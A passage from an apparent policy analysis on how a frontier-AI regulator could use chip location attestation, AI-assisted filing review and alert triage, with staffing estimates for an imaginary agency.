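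Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a location check differs from the Clipper Chip. CAIS Action Fund says the Clipper Chip existed to let the government read private messages, whereas location software would read neither the model nor its data. The check would need only a software update and could not switch off a chip. CAIS Action Fund also points out that Reber himself accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user".

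The supporters have the better argument on location checks. A program that signs a random number can be very simple, and outsiders can confirm that it does nothing else if they can read the code. But the software is no longer optional once the law or the vendor requires it, and a chip's owner cannot easily rule out a later update that adds other functions. Reber's objection is much stronger against the operating licences that Representative Foster wants to require, because those would let someone else stop a chip from working. A regulator that wants both location checks and licences should keep the location key separate from any key that can disable chips, so that someone who stole the location key could not shut chips down.

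Buyers need evidence they can check, such as published code and an independent laboratory that can confirm which code a chip runs, because neither a chipmaker's denial nor a rival government's accusation can settle the matter. In August 2025 the Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). They may have had other motives, such as helping Chinese chipmakers. But if distrust led buyers elsewhere to choose chips without location checks, the regulator could track fewer of the world's chips.

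### An AI reviewer from a regulated company

An agency that wants an AI model to read filings has three main choices. It can pay a frontier developer for access to its best model, which gives the highest quality but makes the agency a customer of a company it regulates. It can run an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) on its own computers. Such a model may be weaker, but nobody can withdraw or change it without the agency's knowledge. Or it can use two models from different suppliers and have officials examine where they disagree, which costs more and gives officials more questions to resolve.

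A conflict could probably arise even if a developer didn't sabotage its model, because models may prefer text that resembles their own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared models' verdicts on chatbot answers with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a win rate about 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure of a bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found stronger evidence with summaries of news articles. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them, and training that improved its recognition also increased the favouritism.

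Those models are several generations old, and neither study used safety filings. But the finding matters to a regulator because developers will often draft filings with their own models. If the agency reviews those filings with the same model, the developer could get a better rating for its wording without trying to.

An agency can measure this itself. It takes a set of filings, has each supplier's model rewrite them without changing any facts, and has every model rate every version. Then:

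self-preference = (own rating − other models' rating of the same text) − usual generosity

Suppose model A gives its own versions an average of 4.2 out of 5, and the other models give those versions 3.8. If A usually scores text it didn't write 0.1 points higher than the others do, the remaining 0.3 points are self-preference, which could change the result for a filing near the pass mark.

A model might also favour the company that made it, whoever wrote the text. The studies did not test this, but the agency can by swapping the companies' names in otherwise identical filings. It should test rivals' models the same way, since a competitor could gain from a harsh review. Whatever the results, the agency should not rely on a company's model alone to review that company's filing.

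The supplier can also change a model after the agency has tested it, so the agency should pay for a version that stays the same until the agency has tested a replacement.

### Keeping filings secret

Filings can contain trade secrets and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If the agency sends one developer's filing to another developer's servers, a competitor could read it, with only a contract to prevent that. The safest course is to run the review model on the agency's own computers. If the best model is only available from its developer's cloud, the agency could ask the developer to run it inside a trusted execution environment and check the attestation itself, using the same technology it asks developers to use.

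The agency's own system can leak too. A tool that searches every filing at once might put one company's secret into a question for another. The agency should therefore store each company's documents separately, and the software should log everyone who opens them.

Collecting less data is often better than adding safeguards to protect it. Bernabei and colleagues recommend that firmware on chips record only a little information, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether a run has passed a compute threshold, and not the training data. Recording whether a run has passed the threshold is a good choice, but the weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and anyone who stole them could run the model. A hash of the weights would usually be enough until the regulator needed to re-run a segment, and the developer could then supply the weights inside a secure facility.

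### One fault in every chip

Sampling works when tampered chips differ from the rest, but if all the chips share a hidden flaw, they will all pass, however many an inspector examines. NVIDIA's post cites Spectre and Meltdown, flaws researchers found in ordinary computer processors, as cases where industry and governments had to respond together.

A second supplier's review tool helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first tool's. Suppose each tool misses 5 percent of serious defects. If their mistakes were independent, both tools would miss 0.25 percent of serious defects. But if the second tool misses half of what the first misses, perhaps because both learned from similar data, both would miss 2.5 percent, ten times as many. An agency can measure this overlap before it pays for the second tool by testing both on planted defects.

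For chip-level checks, a second verifier from a different supplier would protect against a fault in the first verifier's software, but not against a flaw in the chip itself, because both verifiers would accept the same false report. To detect a flaw in the chip, the regulator needs a different kind of evidence, such as power readings or a site visit.

The damage from a leaked key depends on which key it is:

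- If one chip's key leaks, the verifier stops trusting that chip, and an inspector can examine it.
- If the key that approves firmware leaks, the regulator can't trust reports from any chip that would accept the stolen signature until the vendor has replaced the key.
- If the key that certifies chips leaks, the regulator can't tell new certificates from forged ones. It may still trust older ones if it kept its own dated list.

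Checking every chip in person would be impractical. At five minutes each, 100,000 chips would take about 8,300 hours, or more than five staff-years. Checking a random sample of 300 chips at each of 20 sites would take 500 hours, which a few inspectors could manage in a month if travel were quick. The agency should decide in advance which sites to visit first and have inspectors ready.

The regulator also has to decide what companies may do while attestation is broken. If every data centre had to stop, a thief could shut down the industry by publishing a stolen key. But a company could use the gap to hide a training run if nothing changed. A reasonable rule would let licensed sites continue for 30 days on logs and power records, but pause new exports and any new training run close to the cap.

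A vendor could also withdraw its service because of a dispute, bankruptcy or a change of policy. NVIDIA could drop its Fleet Intelligence requirement for overseas neoclouds unless a law or regulation prevented this. If the regulator had the certificates and a copy of the verifier, it could still check signatures for a while, but it would no longer learn about newly revoked keys or get firmware fixes. The regulator should require the vendor to give six months' notice and to deposit the code and documentation with a third party. For AI review, it could keep a backup model that had passed the same tests.

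### Contesting an automated finding

An alert is weak evidence by itself. Suppose 100 of 100,000 registered chips have gone to a forbidden country. A check that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would produce 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 92 percent of alerts would be false.

The consequences should therefore depend on how much the agency knows. An alert can justify a question, and if the company gives no good answer, the agency might pause new licences or send an inspector. A fine or a permanent ban needs evidence that an official has examined and can explain to a judge. Export law already makes a similar distinction, because the Commerce Department can restrict a company on much less evidence than a prosecutor would need. On 23 November 2026, with no charges announced, it put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which bars the company from buying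 advanced chips without a licence. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote the filing as citing a "significant risk" that the listed companies would take part in diversion.

To contest a finding, a company needs the original signed report, the values the verifier expected, the software version and the tool's known error rate. If an AI model flagged a filing, the company also needs the passage in question and the rule it allegedly breaks. The company should be able to request a second test, and an official who hasn't seen the tool's conclusion should decide the appeal.

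If NVIDIA ran the verifier and kept its methods confidential, the accused company could not check them for mistakes, and the agency's main witness might be an employee of the company that sold the chips. If the regulator has good reason to keep some detection methods from potential smugglers, an independent expert could examine them in confidence and report to the court.

The agency should track the share of findings it reverses on appeal. A rising share suggests a problem with the tool or its rules. An absence of appeals may also be a bad sign, if small companies are accepting false findings because a lawyer would cost more than the penalty.

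### When nobody inside understands the tool

An agency can lose the ability to judge its tools without noticing, because everything seems to work as long as the vendor is available to help. One sign is that staff can't explain a failed attestation without the vendor's help. Another is that the agency has renewed a contract for years without testing an alternative.

Turnover makes this worse. If each specialist had a 20 percent chance of leaving in a year, close to the recent turnover among BIS's licensing staff, an agency with one person who understood the verifier would have a 20 percent chance of losing that knowledge. The chance would fall to 4 percent with two people and 0.8 percent with three, if their departures were independent. They might not be, since a reorganisation or a generous offer to the whole team could lead all three to leave.

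Written instructions help, but a yearly exercise would better test whether staff can work without the vendor or the AI tool. Staff could rebuild the verifier from its source code on a clean computer, disconnect it from the vendor and use it to repeat some old decisions. Reviewers could redo a few closed cases without the AI tool. If they reached a different result, the agency would learn whether the tool had been wrong or its staff were out of practice.

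### Which remedies need scarce experts

The agency will have few engineers who understand chips and frontier models, so it matters which of these remedies take up their time.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it can miss | Need for scarce experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split keys | Theft or misuse by one holder | A bad update that every holder approves | Low for signing, high for reviewing firmware |
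| Open verifier code | Hidden rules and features | Flaws nobody looks for, or a difference between the published code and the running program | High, though outsiders can do some of the work |
| Second supplier | Withdrawal of a service, or faults in one product | Faults that both products share | High while setting it up, then moderate |
| Planted errors | Tools, vendors or officials that fail to catch known problems | Problems nobody thought of | Low for simple errors, high for subtle ones |
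| Random manual reviews | Unexpected errors and fading skills | Rare errors outside the sample | Low for deadlines and missing documents, high for evaluations and compute records |

A new agency should begin with planted errors and random manual reviews, because ordinary investigators and lawyers can do much of both from the first month. Requiring open code takes the agency little effort, and universities and security companies may examine the code for free or for a reward. But they will examine what interests them, so the agency can't assume that anyone has read the part it depends on.

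The agency's own experts should spend their time on work that outsiders can't do for it, such as reviewing firmware before the agency signs it and designing errors subtle enough to fool a good tool. They would also have to be available when a key leaked or a flaw appeared, so the agency couldn't fill all their hours with routine cases.

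## Working out how many staff are still needed

Engineers who have to be ready for a leaked key are on the payroll all year, and so are the people who answer alerts and test review software. A staffing estimate has to include them as well as the inspections and reading that the tools replace. The method is simple:

staff = number of cases × hours per case ÷ 1,600

The estimate below is illustrative and uses an imaginary regulator, because no agency yet licenses frontier models or enforces a compute cap. Several of the figures can still be checked against existing regulators' records.

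### A regulator without the tools

Suppose the regulator oversees 150 data centres with an average of 20,000 chips each, and receives 120 filings a year. Inspectors visit each site four times a year, and a visit takes 30 person-days, including preparation and the written report. Each filing takes 400 hours to review.

visits = 150 × 4 × 30 ÷ 200 = 90 staff

filings = 120 × 400 ÷ 1,600 = 30 staff

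The regulator needs 120 people for these two jobs.

Thirty person-days comes to 960 hours per site each year, far less than nuclear inspectors spend. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) gives an average of 5,081 staff hours for inspection and related work at each operating reactor site in 2025. At that rate, 150 data centres would need 476 people. A reactor has much more safety equipment to examine than a data centre, so 476 is better treated as an upper limit than as a target.

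Inspections can also be much shorter. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald suggests that an auditor check the number of servers and look closely at a few of them. The proposal's cost estimate implies about $3,000 per visit. At the NRC's full rate of $318 an hour, that would pay for a little over nine hours of work, compared with 240 hours for the imaginary regulator's visit. Nine hours might be enough to notice missing chips, but not to establish what the remaining ones had been computing.

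For filings, the closest comparison is the NRC's review of topical reports, in which a company asks the agency to approve one method or design feature. The NRC projected that 23 of these reviews would cost between $50,000 and $440,000 each, with a median of $120,000. The median equals about 380 hours at the full rate, or 810 hours at the reduced rate of $148 that the NRC charges for some advanced-reactor work. So 400 hours is reasonable for a filing about one subject, though possibly low. Six of the 23 reviews had already cost more than projected.

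A full licence application takes far longer to review than a routine report. The NRC aims to review a reactor licence renewal in under 14,000 hours, and ten filings of that size would take almost 88 staff. Judging a proposed budget therefore requires knowing how many of the filings are applications and how many are routine reports.

### Fewer visits and faster reading

With location checks, attestation and re-runs, the regulator might visit each site once a year:

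150 × 1 × 30 ÷ 200 = 22.5 staff

This saves 67.5 posts, but the tools do not determine how many visits are enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that neither came from a technical expert.

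The regulator would make the same kind of judgment when deciding how often to visit each site. If it visited on one random day a year, it would have a little under a 50 percent chance of arriving within six months of a diversion. Grunewald's auditors would aim for 95 percent, which would take about 70 inspections a month for every million chips. A regulator that chooses one visit a year is relying on its remote checks to detect the diversions its inspectors don't reach in time.

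The regulator could also visit some sites more often than others. Avellar considers on-site inspections too costly for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports. The regulator could, for example, visit 30 high-risk sites three times a year and the other 120 once every two years, which still comes to 150 visits a year.

For filings, the share of the original work that remains is:

(1 − *a*) + *a* ÷ *s* + *v*

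Here *a* is the share of the work that a tool can help with, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *v* is the extra time spent checking the tool's output, as a share of the original work. If a tool doubles the speed of half the work and checking adds 10 percent, the remaining share is:

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2 + 0.1 = 0.85

The regulator would need 25.5 people for filings, 4.5 fewer than without the tool. The tool saves time only if *v* is less than *a* × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*), which is 25 percent in this example. At 25 percent, staff would spend as much time checking citations and rereading passages as the tool had saved them.

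Making the tool faster would reduce staffing only to a point. Even if it did its half of the work instantly, the total workload would still be 60 percent of the original, and the regulator would need 18 people. A tool that doubled the speed of 80 percent of the work would leave 70 percent of the original workload, or 21 people. If it sped up that same share tenfold, the regulator would need about 11 people, but the tool would have to help reliably with judgments on which the experts themselves often disagree.

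The NRC's experience suggests that a 15 percent saving is realistic but might not require AI. The agency is already cutting its estimates of review time and resources by at least 15 percent, partly by drafting safety evaluations earlier. Six completed reviews used 6 to 43 percent fewer resources than estimated.

### The people behind the tools

The estimate includes 20 additional staff for security, tool testing and keys. Keeping one engineer on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about 5.5 staff. Two of these posts, one for the verifier and one for security, would use 11 of the 20. The other nine would review firmware, maintain the chip registry, plant errors in filings and run the yearly exercise without the vendor. A regulator could manage with fewer staff if it accepted that nobody would respond to a key leaked overnight until morning.

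Twenty people at the NRC's full hourly rate would cost about $10 million a year, more than ten times what IAPS expects location-check software to cost over several years.

The regulator with tools needs 68 people, not counting the staff needed to answer alerts: 22.5 for visits, 25.5 for filings and 20 for support.

### Three hundred alerts a day

The 150 sites have three million chips between them. If the verifier checks each chip daily and 0.01 percent fail for no known reason, it produces 300 alerts a day. An official might need two hours per alert to call the operator, read the logs and decide whether to take the matter further.

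The number of staff depends mainly on how many alerts have the same cause. A failed network switch might silence a whole rack of chips, which an official can treat as one case. With ten alerts to a case:

30 cases × 2 hours × 365 days ÷ 1,600 ≈ 14 staff

This brings the total to about 82, roughly a third below the original 120. If officials handled each alert separately, they would have 300 cases:

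300 cases × 2 hours × 365 days ÷ 1,600 ≈ 137 staff

The regulator would then need about 205 staff, 85 more than if it had never bought the tools. It would need the same number of staff with or without the tools at 114 cases a day, when the average case covers 2.6 alerts.

A rate of 0.01 percent looks optimistic given published fault rates, unless the regulator has a good way to explain most faults automatically. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report from Meta's experience that a training run on 100,000 GPUs suffers a failure every 18 minutes. That is 80 failures a day, or 0.08 percent of the chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, or about 0.06 percent a day. These failures interrupted training, but many would not have stopped a chip from signing a challenge later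 the same day. Attestation can also fail for other reasons, so the true rate could be higher or lower than these figures.

At a daily fault rate of 0.08 percent, the three million chips would have 2,400 faults a day. To reduce these to 300 alerts, software would have to match seven out of every eight faults to a known cause, such as a recorded repair. If it matched only half, the regulator would have 1,200 alerts a day. Even with ten alerts grouped into each case, handling them would take 55 staff, bringing the total staff to 123.

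Repairs add to the problem because a broken chip fails its check every day until it is fixed. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that 2 to 5 percent of its hardware failed each month and that the manufacturer often had to repair it. If 3 percent of the regulator's chips failed each month and each repair took ten days, about 30,000 would be out of service at any time. The registry must therefore record repairs promptly so that the same broken chips don't fill the queue every day.

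Operators are better placed than the regulator to explain faults. Salpekar and colleagues tested a diagnostic program by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. But it used detailed readings from inside the cluster, which an outside regulator would not normally receive. The operator could run such a program and submit its explanations, and the regulator could check a sample of them.

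A few faults would take much longer than two hours. In one of Meta's training jobs, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 percent of the total. Engineers traced them to seven machines, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. If every alert were this difficult, with five alerts and eight hours of work on each, the regulator would need about 110 people for alerts alone. Meta's automated systems handled many of the other faults.

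### When one update sets off every alarm

Alerts will arrive unevenly rather than at a steady 300 a day. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments in which unexpected operating-system updates made honest computers fail attestation. An operator that updated a 20,000-chip site without telling the regulator could trigger 20,000 alerts in one morning. One official might clear them in an afternoon if they were grouped by cause, but handling them separately, at two hours each, would take 25 staff-years.

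Grouping can also hide smuggling. If 20 of those 20,000 chips had left the building that week, an official who closed the whole group as "software update" would miss them. The regulator should recheck every chip before closing such a case, and open a new case for any that still fail. The software can do this with little extra work for staff.

If operators submitted each update for approval in advance, most of the false alerts would not occur. But if approval were slow, they would have to either delay security fixes or install them before approval and trigger the alerts.

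### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone. Some of the changes also affect the regulator without tools.

| Assumption | Staff without tools | Staff with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 120 | 82 |
| Officials handle every alert separately | 120 | 205 |
| Unexplained failures are eight times as common (0.08%) | 120 | 178 |
| An alert case takes eight hours | 120 | 123 |
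| The regulator monitors 14.3 million chips | 120 | 133 |
| Sites need two visits a year with tools | 120 | 104 |
| A visit takes 10 person-days | 60 | 67 |
| Inspection takes as many hours as at a reactor site | 506 | 178 |
| Developers submit twice as many filings | 150 | 107 |
| Checking takes 25% of the original review time | 120 | 86 |
| The review tool does its half instantly | 120 | 74 |
| Support takes 40 people | 120 | 102 |

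The assumptions about alerts matter most and are the hardest to know in advance. A regulator choosing between a better review tool and better fault records should usually start with the records, because even the fastest possible review tool would save only 7.5 more posts.

The 14.3 million figure comes from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which estimated how many AI accelerators the United States would have by the end of 2025. Many would be too old or too weak to matter for frontier training, and a regulator could exclude them. Covering them all would take 65 people for alerts even with good grouping, and the table assumes that the additional chips would add no sites to visit. Legislators can therefore greatly affect staffing by deciding which chips the rule covers.

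The tools also save more staff when the inspections they replace are long. With 10-day visits, the regulator needs 60 people without the tools and 67 with them. With reactor-level inspections, the tools save more than 300 posts. A vendor could make the same product look excellent or useless by choosing a different baseline, so a regulator should measure how long its own visits take before accepting any estimate of the savings.

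The saving could disappear if several assumptions turn out slightly worse than expected. If sites need two visits a year, each alert case covers five alerts, and each case takes four hours, the total rises to 145 staff, although none of these assumptions is extreme. If instead each case covers 20 alerts and takes an hour, 15 people can handle support, and a tool makes 80 percent of the filing work four times faster, the total falls to 56, with the same 10 percent for checking. A budget request should give a range like this and say which measurements would narrow it.

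### Work that stays with people

The estimate covers inspections, filings, alerts and support. It leaves out investigating, making decisions and defending them in court, which are the tasks that tools help with least.

Better detection could increase the investigation workload. Thirty alert cases a day come to 10,950 a year. If one in a hundred led to a 200-hour investigation, with interviews and perhaps a site visit, the regulator would need another 14 staff. A regulator without the tools would also investigate, but perhaps less often, because it would detect fewer problems.

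Decisions take less time, but people with more authority have to make them. If an official and a lawyer spent a total of 20 hours on each of the 120 filings, the work would take 1.5 staff-years. Two court cases a year, each occupying four people for six months, would add four staff-years. AI would hardly change this total of 5.5 staff-years, because the official who refused a licence would still have to explain why.

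The regulator with tools needs about 101 people, including those who handle investigations, decisions and court cases. It needs managers, recruiters and computer support staff on top of that. The NRC classes about 32 percent of its budget as corporate support, so a headcount that covers only inspectors and reviewers would leave an agency well short of staff.

The remaining staff would need different skills. An inspector who can count servers might be able to handle most alert cases after some training, but could not review firmware. The regulator could therefore cut 38 posts and still find recruiting harder, because more of the remaining posts would need engineers.

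### Work that moves to companies

Grunewald's plan would have private firms do the site visits. Importers would have to hire auditors accredited by BIS, which would approve the auditors' plans and penalise auditors that failed to carry them out. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it.

If the imaginary regulator did the same, it could replace its 22.5 inspectors with 6 to 14 supervisors, and its total staff would fall from 82 to between 65 and 73. But auditors would still have to visit the sites. For three million chips, Grunewald's estimate comes to 2,520 inspections and $7.5 million a year, which would pay for about 15 people at the NRC's hourly rate. Together, auditors and supervisors would number 21 to 29, about as many as the inspectors they replaced. They would look mainly for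 diverted chips, so a regulator enforcing a compute cap would still need staff to check what the chips computed.

The arrangement could still be a good one, because auditors could expand as the number of chips grew, without waiting for Congress. Competition might also lead them to cheaper methods, so Grunewald treats the estimated cost, about 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price, as an upper bound.

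Explaining faults would also take companies' time. If the chips had 2,400 faults a day and the regulator saw 300, operators would have to account for the other 2,100. At five minutes each, this would occupy 40 full-time staff, slightly more than the 38 posts the regulator saves. The extra work is probably less than this, because operators already diagnose many faults to keep their chips working and software could write much of the paperwork. A legislature should still count it before describing the tools as a saving to the public.

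In April 2026 the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved changes to its security inspections, under which nuclear plants will run certain exercises themselves while NRC staff observe. The commissioners also told staff to assess whether the agency could bring its cybersecurity inspection capabilities in-house by 2029. An agency may want to hand over routine exercises but keep the expertise it needs to judge them.

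### Why staffing rises first

The regulator cannot cut its staff to 82 as soon as it starts using the tools. Inspectors have to keep visiting sites while engineers find out what the tools miss, and officials must learn which alerts are related. The table gives one possible schedule for the staff cuts.

| Stage | Visits | Filings | Support | Alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tools | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
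| Year 1: build and test | 90 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 140 |
| Year 2: old and new methods side by side | 90 | 36 | 20 | 46 | 192 |
| Year 3: two visits a year | 45 | 25.5 | 20 | 27 | 118 |
| Year 4: one visit a year | 22.5 | 25.5 | 20 | 14 | 82 |

In year 2, a separate team reviews a quarter of the filings again with the tool, which adds about six staff. Grouping also starts at only three alerts per case, improving to five in year 3 and ten in year 4. Staffing peaks at 192, 60 percent above its starting level.

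Over the four years, the regulator uses about 52 more staff-years than if it had kept its old methods. With 38 fewer posts from then on, it would make up the difference during the sixth year. A government that expected savings within one budget cycle would probably conclude that the project had failed, and might cut the inspectors before anyone knew whether the tools worked.

The regulator can lower the peak by starting with fewer sites, but it would take longer to reach the full saving. If it connected only 50 of the 150 in the second year, it would have a third as many alerts and would need about 162 people. Temporary contractors could also do some of the extra work, though when they left, the regulator would lose what they had learned about its alerts.

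A new agency has no existing inspection force to run alongside the tools. Hiring only the staff needed for the final stage would save money but leave the agency with nothing to compare the tools with. It would do better to fully inspect a random third of its sites for the first two years. At four visits a year, this would take 30 inspectors, and the results would show what the remote checks were missing at the other sites.

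Delays are likely too. The NRC planned to have a revised workforce-planning process in place by the end of May 2026, but moved the date to 17 August because parts of the software were late. If an agency has already let its inspectors go, a similar delay leaves it without both the inspectors and the tool meant to do their work.

The NRC's recent staffing is also a reason for caution. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, 357 employees left and 72 joined. Open licence amendment requests for operating reactors rose from 192 at the end of September 2025 to 310 at the end of June 2026. The NRC does not attribute the increase to staff losses. The government shutdown interrupted reviews, and companies submitted more requests than the agency completed. Still, an agency that cuts posts because it expects less work should first check that its queue is getting shorter.

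### Tests before cutting posts

Visits account for 67.5 of the 72 posts that the tools are supposed to save on inspections and filings, so cuts to visits need the strictest tests. In January 2026, the NRC's commissioners set a sensible principle by telling staff to use data to show that any reductions in inspections would be "well-substantiated". An AI regulator could apply this principle by requiring each cut to pass the following tests first.

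| Before the regulator | It should show that |
|---|---|
| Goes from four visits to two | For a year, remote checks flagged at least 95% of the problems that inspectors found and the checks were meant to detect |
| Goes from two visits to one | The same result held for another year, including at sites where a test team had deliberately hidden chips or disguised work |
| Cuts reviewers | Reviewers using the tool took no more than 85% of the usual time, with checking included, and missed no more serious defects |
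| Cuts alert staff | For six months, including a major firmware update, alerts took no more than 60 staff hours a day and the backlog did not grow |
| Moves work to auditors | Inspectors who revisited a random sample of sites found few problems that the auditors had missed |

The first test covers only what the tools are supposed to detect, but inspectors will also find other things. They might notice unregistered chips in boxes, or an employee might privately tell them about a hidden cluster. The regulator should count these discoveries separately and ask how it would have learned of them with fewer visits. If most of its serious cases began this way, it should keep the visits even if the tools pass the test.

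The regulator shouldn't treat a fall in violations as proof that fewer inspections are safe. Findings at US nuclear reactors fell from 489 in 2024 to 299 in 2025, but the government shutdown kept the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from completing some inspections. Plants may also have improved, and we can't tell from the totals alone how much each factor contributed.

The test for reviewers needs careful design, because a 15 percent saving is easy to miss among filings of very different lengths. Suppose review times typically vary by 50 percent of the average. If the regulator gave half its filings to reviewers with the tool and half to reviewers without it, the number needed in each group would be roughly:

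16 × (0.50 ÷ 0.15)² ≈ 178

This would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5 percent level of statistical significance. But it would need 356 filings, or three years' worth. Having two teams review the same filings removes most of the variation. If the difference between the teams' times typically varied by 25 percent of the average, the regulator would need only:

8 × (0.25 ÷ 0.15)² ≈ 22

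The 30 filings that the second team reviews in year 2 would therefore be enough to measure how long reviews take. They would probably contain too few serious defects to measure how accurate the reviews are, so the regulator would also have to plant some.

After passing a test, the regulator should keep the money for the old posts for another year and decide in advance what would make it resume the visits. It might return to quarterly visits if a planted diversion went unreported, if the verifier was out of service for more than 30 days, or if alert cases stayed above 114 a day for three months, because the tools would then require more staff than they saved. Inspectors who had moved to alert work could return to visits within weeks, but recruiting and training replacements for those who had left might take a year or more.
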